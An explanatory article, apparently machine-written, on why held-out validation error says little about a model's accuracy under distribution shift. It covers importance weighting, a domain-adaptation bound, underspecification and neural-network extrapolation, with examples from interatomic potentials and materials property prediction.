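# Held-out validation error, out-of-distribution performance and tests of physical law

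## What does held-out validation error measure?

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer tunes until the function reproduces a set of known examples, the training data. Chemists, materials scientists and engineers use such models to predict quantities that are slow to calculate or expensive to measure, such as the energy of a molecule or the motion of a fluid. A model with enough weights can store its training data, so a good fit to that data is little evidence that it will predict other cases accurately. Researchers therefore measure held-out validation error, which is the model's average error on cases that come from the same source as the training data but were not used to fit the model. Most published comparisons between models use this error or a closely related measure.

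### Setting data aside

Researchers usually start with one pool of examples, each pairing an input, such as the positions of the atoms in a crystal, with a known answer, such as the crystal's energy. They split the pool at random into three sets. They use the training set to fit the model's weights and the validation set to choose settings outside the fit, called hyperparameters, such as how many layers a neural network should have or when training should stop. The test set is for the final evaluation. *VERaiPHY* (Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2026), an introduction to statistical standards for machine learning in physics, rules out using the test set for training or model design. *Guest Editorial* (Rupp, von Lilienfeld and Burke, 2018) also rules out using it for preprocessing. For example, if a researcher rescales the inputs by the average of the whole pool, information from the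 held-out cases influences the model. Many authors use "validation error" and "test error" loosely, and for most purposes it matters only that the cases stayed out of the fit.

Where data are scarce, researchers often prefer cross-validation. They divide the pool into k equal parts, or folds, train a model on all but one of them, measure its error on the part left out, and repeat until every part has had its turn. The result is the average of the k errors:

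$$CV_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} L_i$$

Cross-validation uses every example for both training and validation, but it produces k different models, none of which is the one the researcher fits to all the data. Gorriz (2026) points out in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* that the cross-validation average need not equal the error of that final model. The training sets also overlap, so the k results depend on one another, and a confidence interval that treats them as independent can be too narrow. In a small and varied sample, some training sets may contain no examples of a rare subgroup.

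### The average and what it estimates

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, separate two quantities that are easy to run together. One is the empirical error, which anyone can compute from n held-out cases:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here f is the model, x is an input, y is the correct answer, and the loss ℓ is a rule that turns a prediction and an answer into a penalty. If the penalty is the size of the miss, ignoring its sign, the average is the mean absolute error (MAE). It has the units of the quantity itself. An MAE of 0.03 electronvolts (eV, the usual unit of energy for atoms) means that predictions miss by 0.03 eV on average, and a few may miss by far more. Another common score, R², compares the model with a crude rival that always predicts the mean answer:

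$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - f(x_i))^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

R² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the mean, and negative for a worse one. Its denominator is the spread of the true answers, so the same errors give a lower R² when those answers are close together.

The other quantity is the expected error, and it is the one researchers actually want:

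$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),\, y)\big]$$

Held-out validation error estimates a model's average loss over an endless supply of new cases from the probability distribution P, much as an opinion poll estimates the view of a population. Nobody can compute that average, because nobody knows P. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for the estimate to be valid: the held-out data must be independent of the model, they must be drawn independently from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them.

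P is the distribution that produced the held-out data. A random split takes the training and held-out sets from one pool, so P is also the training distribution. The estimate applies to later use of the model only if the later cases are also independent draws from P. The split does not test whether they are, because shuffling makes the held-out cases resemble the training cases whatever the pool contains.

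In standard usage, generalisation means accuracy on new data from the same underlying distribution, as Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) define it in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*. A chemist who reads that a model "generalises well" may reasonably think it is also accurate on data from other distributions.

### How precise the estimate is

When the conditions hold, the estimate is excellent. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent, bounded numbers can stray from its expected value. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

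$$\big|\hat{R}(f) - R(f)\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 10,000 held-out cases and 95% probability, δ = 0.05 and 2/δ = 40. The logarithm of 40 is about 3.69, and dividing it by 20,000 and taking the square root gives a margin of about 0.014. A model with a held-out error of 0.050 therefore has, with 95% probability, a true average error between roughly 0.036 and 0.064. Making the margin ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many cases. The margin does not depend on the size of the model or the difficulty of the problem.

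The thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives the proof. The model f is fixed before anyone looks at the held-out data. Because the held-out cases are independent draws from P and f does not depend on them, the losses of f on these cases are also independent, and each has expected value R(f). Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies. The same argument fails on the training set because the fitting procedure chose f to make the training losses small.

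Hoeffding's inequality is based on the largest possible variation in losses, so the real margin is often tighter. Gorriz also gives a Bernstein-type bound, which accounts for the variance of the loss. If losses have a standard deviation of 0.1 and there are 10,000 cases, then with 95% probability the true error exceeds the measured error by at most about 0.003, compared with 0.012 under the one-sided Hoeffding bound. An error in electronvolts has no natural upper limit of 1, so one has to justify a limit, and the margin grows in proportion to it.

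The model is supposed to be fixed in advance, but research groups routinely try many models on one held-out set and keep the best. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) repeats a warning from 1973 that the best model's error on such a set underestimates its true error, sometimes substantially. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), the deviation is of order √(log k / n) for k models chosen independently of the held-out data, but the bias can reach √(k/n) if each choice can draw on earlier scores. With 1,000 models and 10,000 cases, those come to about 0.03 and 0.3. A bias of 0.3 would make the score worthless, but that is a worst case, and replication studies suggest that popular benchmarks still track real progress after years of reuse. Overuse of test sets therefore seems easier to manage than a change in where the cases come from, which the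 inequality does not account for.

### Parameter space and chemical space

New cases can differ from old ones in the settings of a system or in what the system consists of. A system's parameter space is the set of all values that its adjustable physical quantities, such as length or load, can take (not the weights of a model). In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated eight kinds of physical dynamics, including waves and fluid-like flows. They varied how much the system changes from one frame to the next and how complicated its starting state is, with five settings of each, which gives a grid of 25 cells. They trained models on three cells along the diagonal, from small changes with simple starts to large changes with complex ones, and tested them on all 25. In the hardest cells, the error was roughly seven to eight times its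 level in the three training cells. A validation set of any size, split at random from the training data, would have contained only cases from those three cells and so could not have revealed this increase.

Chemical space is the set of possible molecules or materials, described by their elements and structure. For crystals with the formula AB₂C₂, where A, B and C are different elements, a choice of 80 elements gives 80 × 79 × 78 = 492,960 ways to assign them, even before counting different arrangements of the atoms. Rupp and colleagues note that the number of possible compounds grows combinatorially with the number of atoms and of distinct elements, and is far too large to cover with quantum calculations. Databases cover a small part of this space, and do so unevenly. *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) attributes the overly optimistic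 results of random splits to redundancy in materials datasets, where a held-out material is often very similar to one in the training set.

### Interatomic potentials and density functional theory

Much of the evidence on this subject comes from interatomic potentials, which are functions that give the energy E of a set of atoms from their positions. The force on each atom is the negative derivative of that energy with respect to the atom's position, F = −∂E/∂r. In molecular dynamics, a computer uses these forces to solve Newton's equation of motion step by step and follow the atoms through time. Experts designed the formulas for traditional potentials and fitted them to particular substances. Machine-learned potentials instead use a flexible function fitted to energies and forces from quantum calculations. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed,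 Rein and colleagues, 2026) describes the current ambition as a single pre-trained potential that works across much of chemistry with little or no adaptation.

The quantum calculations are usually density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method that works with the density of the electrons instead of fully describing how each one moves with all the others. More exact methods are feasible only for smaller molecules. DFT handles larger systems, though less reliably, and is still too slow for long simulations or wide searches. A good machine-learned potential gives nearly the same energies as DFT in a fraction of the time. Researchers often take both the training and the test answers from DFT, so the potential's MAE normally measures how far its predictions are from DFT's results, not from the true values. A potential with no held-out error would still reproduce DFT's mistakes.

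### When the distribution changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution on which researchers trained and validated a model and the one on which they use it. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) writes it as p_train ≠ p_test and sorts it by what changes. Any distribution of cases splits into two factors, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x): how often each input occurs, and which answer goes with it. In covariate shift the inputs change while the relation between input and answer stays the same. In concept shift the relation itself changes. (The survey adds label shift, a change in how often each answer occurs.)

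Migration barriers are a good example of covariate shift. A migration barrier is the energy that an atom must overcome to move from one site in a solid to the next, and it governs how well a battery material conducts ions. Training sets for interatomic potentials consist largely of atoms near their resting positions, with few examples of atoms at the top of a barrier, where they are squeezed between their neighbours. The same quantum mechanics applies in both positions, so only the distribution of inputs differs. Creed and colleagues cite benchmarks in which barrier errors of 0.74 eV occur alongside an energy error of 0.008 eV, about ninety times smaller.

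Changing the DFT approximation causes concept shift because the same crystal then has a different reference energy. Laboratory instruments can also cause concept shift. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) describes an algorithm that labels sprays of particles in a collider. The algorithm's efficiency depends on how many collisions happen at once. If that dependence differs between the training simulation and the real detector, fixed corrections for efficiency will be wrong.

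A model that had captured the true relation between atomic positions and energy would remain accurate under any change in its inputs, without new data. But if the relation itself changed, even that model would need information about what had changed.

### Why discovery needs unfamiliar cases

Searching for new materials means deliberately seeking distribution shift, because the aim is a compound that nobody has made, often with a property better than any on record. *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026) compares ways of splitting data with this aim in mind. A random split tests predictions about materials similar to known ones. Holding out entire structural groups, or every material whose energy lies beyond a threshold, gives a more realistic test of the search for something new. However, even these splits can only test predictions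 about materials that someone has already studied, because scoring a prediction requires a known answer.

Rupp and colleagues held in 2018 that a model makes "uncontrolled and essentially arbitrary errors" outside the distribution of its training data. Eight years later, Creed and colleagues report potentials that transfer across phases, scales and chemical environments in ways that would once have seemed implausible, though they regard most of these successes as sophisticated interpolation over broad datasets. So failure in a new region is not certain. But two models with the same held-out error may differ completely in how well they transfer, and we can't tell from that error which will do better. Measuring the error in the new region would distinguish them, but that requires reference answers from the region, and the model was meant to save the work of producing those.

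Some properties of a model can be checked without reference answers, such as whether its predictions obey physical laws that hold in both the old and new regions. What could these checks show that an average error cannot?

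## Why does a low average error promise so little in a new region?

A model can have a very small held-out error and still fail on a new kind of input, for four reasons. An average can hide failures that are rare in the validation set but common elsewhere. Reweighting the average to suit a new region works only if the validation set has enough cases from that region. Many functions fit the same data equally well. Beyond its data, a neural network tends to extrapolate in a straight or flat line, whatever the true relation does there.

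### Rare failures disappear in the average

Suppose that an interatomic potential misses the forces by 0.02 eV/Å in 99% of configurations (arrangements of the atoms) and by 1.0 eV/Å in the other 1%. The unit is electronvolts per ångström, and an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre. The mean absolute error is

$$0.99 \times 0.02 + 0.01 \times 1.0 \approx 0.03 \text{ eV/Å}$$

Jacobs, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to machine learning interatomic potentials*, give 0.02 to 0.04 eV/Å as typical of a very good fit, so this potential would pass. Now suppose that someone uses it in a simulation where half the configurations are of the rare kind:

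$$0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 1.0 = 0.51 \text{ eV/Å}$$

The average error is seventeen times larger, though the potential is the same. In general, if $r_k$ is the average error on cases of kind k and $p_k$ is their share of the validation set, the held-out error is the sum of $p_k r_k$ over all k. In a new application the shares are different, and nobody can work out the new average error from the old one without knowing each $r_k$.

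Jacobs and colleagues describe a hypothetical researcher who wants to know how fast lithium moves through a solid battery material and trains a potential on DFT simulations of it. Lithium ions rarely hop between sites, so very few training configurations have an ion at the top of the migration barrier. The potential can have a low error on every type of atom and still give the wrong energy at that point, which makes the predicted diffusion rate wrong too. In the standard approximation, the hopping rate is proportional to $e^{-E_a/k_BT}$, where $E_a$ is the height of the barrier, $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature $k_BT$ is about 0.026 eV, so a barrier that is 0.1 eV too low makes the predicted hopping rate nearly 50 times too high.

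Amirian, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *FP-DeErr*, looked for such errors in eleven foundation potentials, which are meant to cover a wide range of materials. They call the masking of rare errors the dilution effect. They counted an atom as far from equilibrium if the DFT force on it exceeded 1 eV/Å. About 27% of atoms in the MatPES dataset meet this condition. On MatPES, the early potential M3GNet had an average error in force magnitude of 0.44 eV/Å over all atoms and 0.98 eV/Å over those far from equilibrium, which implies about 0.24 eV/Å for the rest. In another dataset, MPtrj, only 6% of atoms are far from equilibrium. If M3GNet had the same error on each kind of atom there, its average would be about 0.29 eV/Å, a third lower only because fewer atoms are far from equilibrium.

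Amirian and colleagues also computed barriers along 154 migration paths. The average barrier error ranged from about 0.05 eV for the best potentials to 0.17 eV for the worst, and most of the potentials tended to underestimate the barriers. By the formula above, errors of these sizes change the hopping rate at room temperature by factors of about 7 and 700. Yet in preliminary simulations of lithium diffusion in one chloride, several of the potentials gave activation energies comparable to those from DFT simulations. Diffusion depends on many hops along different paths, so it may be less sensitive to errors on any one path. Amirian and colleagues warn against treating this agreement as evidence that the underlying energies are right, and their simulations also departed from the expected dependence on temperature.

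The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is a better warning of large errors than the MAE. It is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more. In the force example the RMSE is 0.10 eV/Å, over three times the MAE. *How to validate machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2022) explains that the RMSE is never smaller than the MAE and that large errors raise it. A wide gap between the two therefore points to a few very bad predictions. UMA, a more recent foundation potential, had an MAE of 0.56 eV/Å on MatPES and an RMSE of 7.93. Leaving out the 2.7% of atoms with errors above 1 eV/Å reduces its MAE to 0.12.

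The RMSE is a single number, so it doesn't show which configurations have large errors. It also can't reflect errors on kinds of configurations that are missing from the validation set. If one configuration in 10,000 is of a certain kind, the probability that a random validation set of 1,000 contains none of that kind is $0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.90$.

In *Accelerating the Training and Improving the Reliability of Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, Kang, Purcell and colleagues (2024) trained potentials for 112 materials, all with test errors below 0.001 eV per atom for energies and 0.01 eV/Å for forces. Ten still gave wrong results for metastable states, which can last for a while although they are not the most stable arrangements. In copper iodide, defects form spontaneously at room temperature, but in the DFT simulations they appeared only after more than 35 picoseconds, if at all.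 A potential trained on a run without defects missed the defect state in 30 simulations of a nanosecond each.

The potential for silver gallium selenide had the opposite fault, a metastable state that does not exist in DFT. Kang and colleagues removed this false state by adding training data. The new potential was better for simulations, even though its average error on the held-out test set was higher because it fit ordinary vibrations slightly less well.

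An average error is much more useful when the validation data come from the conditions in which the model will be used. *Dyna-Mat* (2026), a benchmark of potentials in simulations at finite temperature, reports that force errors on configurations from such simulations correlate strongly with errors in a material's structure and vibrations. But they correlate poorly with errors in pressure, so validation error can be a poor guide to some quantities even when the data come from the right conditions.

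### Reweighting the validation set

If the problem is the mix of cases, one remedy is to give the rare cases more weight. Let P be the distribution of the validation data, with density p(x), and let Q be the distribution in the new region, with density q(x). Suppose that the relation between input and answer is the same in both, so that this is covariate shift. Then the expected error in the new region is

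$$R_Q(f) = \int q(x)\,\ell(x)\,dx = \int p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_P\big[w(x)\,\ell(x)\big], \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

where ℓ(x) is the model's loss on input x. This is the importance-weighting identity. The weight w is the number of times more common an input is in the new region than in the old one. In the force example the common configurations get a weight of 0.5/0.99 ≈ 0.51 and the rare ones 0.5/0.01 = 50, and the weighted average comes to 0.51 eV/Å, as it should. No new DFT calculations are necessary. One needs only the weights, which depend on the inputs and not on the answers.

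*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) states that the identity requires Q to be absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that any set of inputs with zero probability under P must also have zero probability under Q. The new region must therefore lie inside the support of the old distribution.

In practice the method breaks down well before that limit. Where p is small and q is not, w is huge, and a few validation cases dominate the average. According to *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026), such an average behaves as if it came from far fewer observations. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

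$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]}$$

In the force example, the average squared weight is about 25, so 10,000 validation cases are about as informative as 400 from the new region. If the rare kind made up one configuration in 10,000 instead of one in 100, its weight would be 5,000, and the same 10,000 cases would be about as informative as four.

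With continuous inputs, the weights often have no upper limit. Suppose P is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Q is the same distribution shifted right by μ. The weight is then $w(x) = e^{\mu x - \mu^2/2}$, which grows without limit as x increases, and the average of its square under P is $e^{\mu^2}$. As a result, 10,000 validation cases from P are worth about 3,700 from Q when μ = 1, 183 when μ = 2, and only 1.2 when μ = 3. When several independent inputs shift, the squares of the shifts add, so a shift of one standard deviation in each of nine inputs is as bad as a shift of three standard deviations in one.

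*Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) calls unbounded weights "quite common", but *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the theory assumes weights that are either bounded or known exactly. Weights can be unbounded even when the two distributions are not very far apart overall. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) constructs a pair of distributions that depend on a radius. As the radius shrinks, the total variation between them (the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of inputs) remains stable, while the largest weight grows without limit. Using weights in training can even do harm. In simulations for *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, models fitted to the old region without correction could outperform corrected ones, even when the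 correction used the true weights.

If part of the new region lies outside the support of P, the expected error has two parts:

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[w(x)\,\ell(x)\big] + \int_{p(x)=0} q(x)\,\ell(x)\,dx$$

Validation data can help estimate the first part but don't limit the second, because P never produces cases outside its support. If the loss ℓ lies between 0 and 1 and 30% of the new cases fall outside the support, the second part could be anything from 0 to 0.3. If ℓ is an error in electronvolts, the second part has no upper limit.

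### A bound with two hidden terms

A well-known theorem connects the error in one region to the error in another without any weights. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider models that answer yes or no, such as a model that classifies crystals as stable or unstable. They call the old distribution the source, S, and the new one the target, T. The error ε is the probability of a wrong answer. If a learning method chooses a model h from some class H of possible models, then

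$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda$$

The middle term is a measure of how different the two distributions are for models of this class:

$$d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in H} \big|\Pr\nolimits_S[h \ne h'] - \Pr\nolimits_T[h \ne h']\big|$$

The divergence term is large if two models in H can agree on almost every source case but disagree on most target cases. The last term, λ, is the smallest value of $\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T$ that any single model in H can achieve. It is large if no model in H does well on both the source and the target.

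To prove the bound, let h\* be the model with the smallest combined error. If h is wrong on a target case, then either h\* is also wrong or the two disagree, so $\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \Pr_T[h \ne h^*]$. By the definition of the middle term, h and h\* disagree on the target at most $\frac{1}{2}d_{H\Delta H}$ more often than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens with probability at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, with $\lambda = \varepsilon_S(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h^*)$.

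Held-out validation error estimates only the $\varepsilon_S(h)$ term of the bound. Estimating the difference between the distributions requires inputs from the new region, but not their correct answers. Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better it does, the larger the difference. This is feasible for a materials search because candidate structures are easy to write down. But λ depends on the correct answers in the target region. Two target regions could have the same inputs but different answers, and therefore very different values of λ, even though the model's validation error and the measured difference were the same for both.

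The finite-sample version of the theorem adds the term $4\sqrt{(2d\ln(2m) + \ln(2/\delta))/m}$, where m is the number of unlabelled cases from each distribution, d is the VC dimension of H (a measure of how flexible the class is), and 1 − δ is the probability with which the bound holds. With d = 1,000, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this term alone is about 5.6. An error probability can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information for a class that flexible unless the samples are much larger. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a model may do well in a region where the bound is useless.

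The theorem is more useful for showing what transfer depends on. A flexible class of models makes λ small because it probably contains one that is accurate in both regions. But it also contains pairs of models that agree on the source and disagree on the target, which makes the middle term large. A guarantee therefore requires a class that is narrow but still contains a model accurate in both regions.

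### Many functions fit the same data

Even if the error is close to zero on an enormous validation set, the data don't determine the function. Let f be a model and u a function that is zero on the support of P and arbitrary outside it. Then f + u makes the same predictions as f on every case that P can produce, so the two have the same training error and the same held-out error, although they differ by u outside the support. More validation data from P can't separate them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this kind of problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The learning method selects one of the many possible functions through its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of function it tends to settle on when the data leave several possible.

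A pendulum is a good example because its law is so simple. For small swings, a pendulum of length L has the period

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$$

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 m/s². Suppose that someone who doesn't know the law has the periods for lengths spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 m and fits a straight line to them by least squares. The result is about T = 0.961 + 1.024L, in seconds and metres. Within the range, the line is off by about 1% on average and by 4% at worst, and its R² is 0.995. With timing errors of a few per cent, a modest set of held-out measurements would hardly distinguish it from the true law. But at 9 m the line gives a period of 10.2 seconds, and the correct value is 6.0. The prediction is 69% too long.

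A parabola fits the same data much better, with an average error of roughly 0.1%, but at 9 m it gives a period of about minus 7 seconds. A researcher who chose between the line and the parabola by held-out error would pick the parabola and get the worse prediction.

The square-root law's constant also has to come from the data. If timing errors make it 1% too large, the predicted period is 1% too long at both 1 m and 9 m. Under the law, making a pendulum nine times longer triples its period whatever the starting length, so a measurement at 1 m determines the predicted period at 9 m. Webb, Dulberg and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation*, give a similar explanation for the reach of physics in general. Laws discovered on Earth make precise predictions about distant galaxies because they have symmetries, meaning that they stay the same under changes such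 as a shift in place or time. But the periods between 0.5 and 1.5 m don't guarantee that the same pattern continues, so extending the square-root law to 9 m relies on an assumption about the world as well as on the fit.

Foundation potentials with similar average errors can also differ in how well they predict stability. Amirian and colleagues tested how well potentials identify the most stable mixture in families of selenides and tellurides, where competing structures often differ by only a few thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. M3GNet, GRACE and MACE had nearly the same average energy error, between 0.049 and 0.053 eV per atom, but M3GNet agreed with DFT on the most stable mixture in 23% of the families, GRACE in 45% and MACE in 41%. A potential's stability ranking depends on whether its errors on competing structures cancel, which the average size of those errors does not show.

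Researchers can get some warning of underspecification by training several models and comparing their predictions. Kang and colleagues trained six potentials for each material, using different subsets of the data and different random starting weights, and measured uncertainty by the standard deviation of the predictions. The potentials agree where training data are plentiful and diverge outside those regions, so a large spread marks configurations that need new DFT calculations. Kang and colleagues treat the spread only as a qualitative signal, and it can miss errors that all the models share. For example, straight lines fitted to different samples of the pendulum data would all give nearly the same wrong period at 9 m, about 10 seconds.

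### Straight lines and flat lines beyond the data

Neural networks have inductive biases of their own, and for simple networks researchers can work out what these imply outside the training range. The most common building block is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces a negative number by zero and leaves a positive one as it is. For a single input x, a network with one layer of these units computes

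$$f(x) = c + \sum_j a_j \max(0,\; w_j x + b_j)$$

Each unit adds one bend, at $x = -b_j/w_j$. The function is straight between bends, so it is a straight line beyond the last one. This argument doesn't show where the last bend is, and that bend could be far outside the data.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that a two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line along any direction from the origin. The difference between its slope and the final slope shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. The proof applies to an idealised network that is infinitely wide and learns in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the predictions became straight almost as soon as they left the training range, and a straight-line fit to them always had an R² above 0.99. The networks failed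 to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. A pendulum's period is proportional to the square root of its length. A network that matched the true curve up to 1.5 m and then continued along the curve's slope at that point would give a period of 8.6 seconds at 9 m, which is 43% too long.

If the true function is linear, a ReLU network can extrapolate it correctly, but even this depends on the training data. Xu and colleagues proved that an idealised network converges to the right linear function if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, the error was much larger when one input never varied in training or when some inputs were always negative. In a materials model, the input that never varied might be temperature, if every training example came from the same temperature.

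Other networks use the sigmoid or the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) instead of the ReLU. Both are S-shaped curves that level off at either end. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, argue that such networks extrapolate badly because they combine many copies of one kind of function, and that a model with more varied parts would do better. They measure variety by the differential equations that the parts satisfy. As a test, they compared a standard sigmoid network with a sum of smaller sigmoid networks of different depths. Both were trained on one range of a known function and tested on another. The mean squared errors outside the training range were:

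| Function | Proposed network | Standard network |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 0.082 | 1.172 |
| Quadratic | 0.149 | 0.218 |
| Complex periodic | 0.416 | 1.592 |
| Tanh | 0.0076 | 0.0018 |

The standard network's result for the sine is very poor. Always answering zero would give a mean squared error of at most 1, because a standard sine stays between -1 and 1. The proposed network reduced the sine error by a factor of 14, but its error for tanh was about four times that of the standard network. Both tanh and the standard sigmoid network level off outside the training range, so the network's bias happened to suit the function. Xu and colleagues had similarly found that tanh networks extrapolated tanh well, given a wide enough training range, but not other functions.

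On real electricity data, the proposed network's error was 23% lower than the standard network's for the shortest forecast but only 1% lower for the longest, where an improvement would be most useful. These figures are based on averages of three runs, with no measure of how much the runs differed, so the 1% difference could easily be due to chance.

Dakhmouche and Gorji support their argument with two propositions, and the more convincing one concerns networks with tanh or sigmoid units. As x goes to infinity, the input to each first-layer unit either stays constant or grows without limit. A growing input pushes the unit to the flat end of its curve, so later layers receive almost constant inputs. The network's output therefore approaches a constant at an exponential rate. The proof is sound, but it does not establish the informal version of the proposition, in which the network converges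 to a constant "as it approaches the border of the training domain". The rate depends on the weights. A unit that computes tanh(0.1x) has only reached 0.72 at x = 9 and is still rising, so the output of a network with small weights could keep curving well beyond its training data. A network that did level off at the edge of the pendulum data would give a period of about 2.5 seconds at 9 m, which is 59% too short.

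The same result applies to the proposed network, since a sum of functions that level off also levels off. Its better scores must therefore come from what it does at moderate distances. The restriction on what networks can approximate comes from the levelling off alone. The proposition also states that the differential equation a network satisfies has constant solutions, and Dakhmouche and Gorji take this as a restriction too, but an equation with constant solutions can also have solutions that aren't constant. For example, y″ + y = 0 has the constant solution y = 0, but the sine also satisfies it.

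The other proposition is meant to show that a model without varied parts can't extrapolate. It states that if the parts lack variety, some smooth function always fits the data as closely as one likes but lies arbitrarily far from everything the model can produce. Dakhmouche and Gorji prove this only when all the parts satisfy one linear differential equation with constant coefficients, a condition that sigmoid networks do not meet in general.

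The proof also has a gap. It starts from a function the model can't represent and corrects it at each data point, but it limits each correction to a tiny amount, ε/n, and then treats the corrected function as if it fitted the data. A function that is off by 5 at some point is still off by 4.99 after a correction of 0.01. The result can be proved another way, by taking any smooth function through the data and adding a large multiple of a smooth function that is zero at every data point and that the model can't represent.

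With that repair, the proposition restates underspecification. Its distance is the largest gap anywhere on an interval containing the data, so the disagreement may lie between two data points and not involve extrapolation. The proposition also counts against any narrow family of functions. The family T = c√L, with its single constant c, can't match most smooth curves through a few measured periods either, yet it extrapolates correctly because real pendulums follow it. Varied parts are useful if they let a model express the true relation, but they don't make the learning method choose that relation over the others that fit. Dakhmouche and Gorji acknowledge that extrapolation is ill-posed in general, and they address this by preferring functions that satisfy simpler equations. That preference is an additional assumption, and held-out data from the old region can't test it.

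Xu and colleagues conclude that networks extrapolate on nonlinear tasks when the right nonlinearity is built into their structure or their inputs. For the pendulum, one could give the network √L instead of L. The true relation is then a straight line, which is also how a ReLU network extrapolates. But to choose √L, one has to already know the law, or at least suspect it.

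## How well does held-out error predict results on new chemistry?

In theory, a model with a very low held-out error can be wrong by any amount in a region its data did not cover. To find out how often this happens, researchers can withhold a whole region of chemical space, such as every compound of fluorine, train a model on the rest, and test it on the withheld part. The reference values already exist, so the test needs no new quantum calculations. In materials science, models pass most of these tests and fail a few badly. Held-out error is also used to rank competing models, and how well that ranking holds for new chemistry depends on how far the new chemistry is from the training data.

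### Withholding one element at a time

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran over 700 such tests in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*. They used three databases of quantum calculations: JARVIS (76,000 entries), the Materials Project (146,000) and OQMD (about a million). In each test, they withheld all materials that contained a certain element, contained any element from a certain row (period) or column (group) of the periodic table, or had a certain crystal symmetry. They skipped cases with fewer than 200 materials to test on. Their main target was formation energy, the energy of a compound relative to its pure elements.

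They compared five models. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which sorts materials by a series of questions about their features. XGBoost also uses trees, but adds them one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. GMP is a neural network that works from a description of the electron density. ALIGNN is a graph neural network, which represents a crystal as atoms joined by bonds. LLM-Prop is a language model that takes a written description of the crystal as its input. With a random split of the Materials Project, 80% for training and 20% for testing, the scores were:

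| Model | MAE (eV/atom) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ALIGNN | 0.033 | 0.996 |
| GMP | 0.052 | 0.992 |
| LLM-Prop | 0.063 | 0.981 |
| XGBoost | 0.078 | 0.979 |
| Random forest | 0.090 | 0.970 |

When Li and colleagues withheld one element at a time from the training data, ALIGNN still had an R² above 0.95 in 85% of the tasks, and XGBoost did in 68%. This is surprisingly good, because the training data contained nothing about how the missing element bonds with others. The likely reason is that ALIGNN and tree models such as XGBoost receive basic attributes of each element, such as its period, its group and its electronegativity (how strongly it attracts electrons). These attributes can place a missing element between known ones, as selenium lies between sulfur and tellurium.

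LLM-Prop receives only a symbol for each element. It was the worst model in most of these tasks, although its held-out error was lower than either tree model's. *Benchmarking machine learning and molecular dynamics methods*, a comparison of methods for organic liquids, cites a similar result for molecules, where the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar compounds depended more on the representation than on the model. With a suitable representation, even a small dataset can be enough. Li and colleagues trained XGBoost on about 1,200 structures made only of the six metals from chromium to copper. Its R² for a metal left out of training was between 0.87 and 0.93, compared with 0.93 for a random split.

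The bad failures were for hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. For hydrogen and fluorine R² was negative, which is worse than always predicting the average. All five models overestimated the formation energies of hydrogen and fluorine compounds. An error in one direction can ruin R² while leaving the order of the materials intact. If every prediction is too high by the same amount b, and the true energies have standard deviation s, then

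$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{b^2}{s^2}$$

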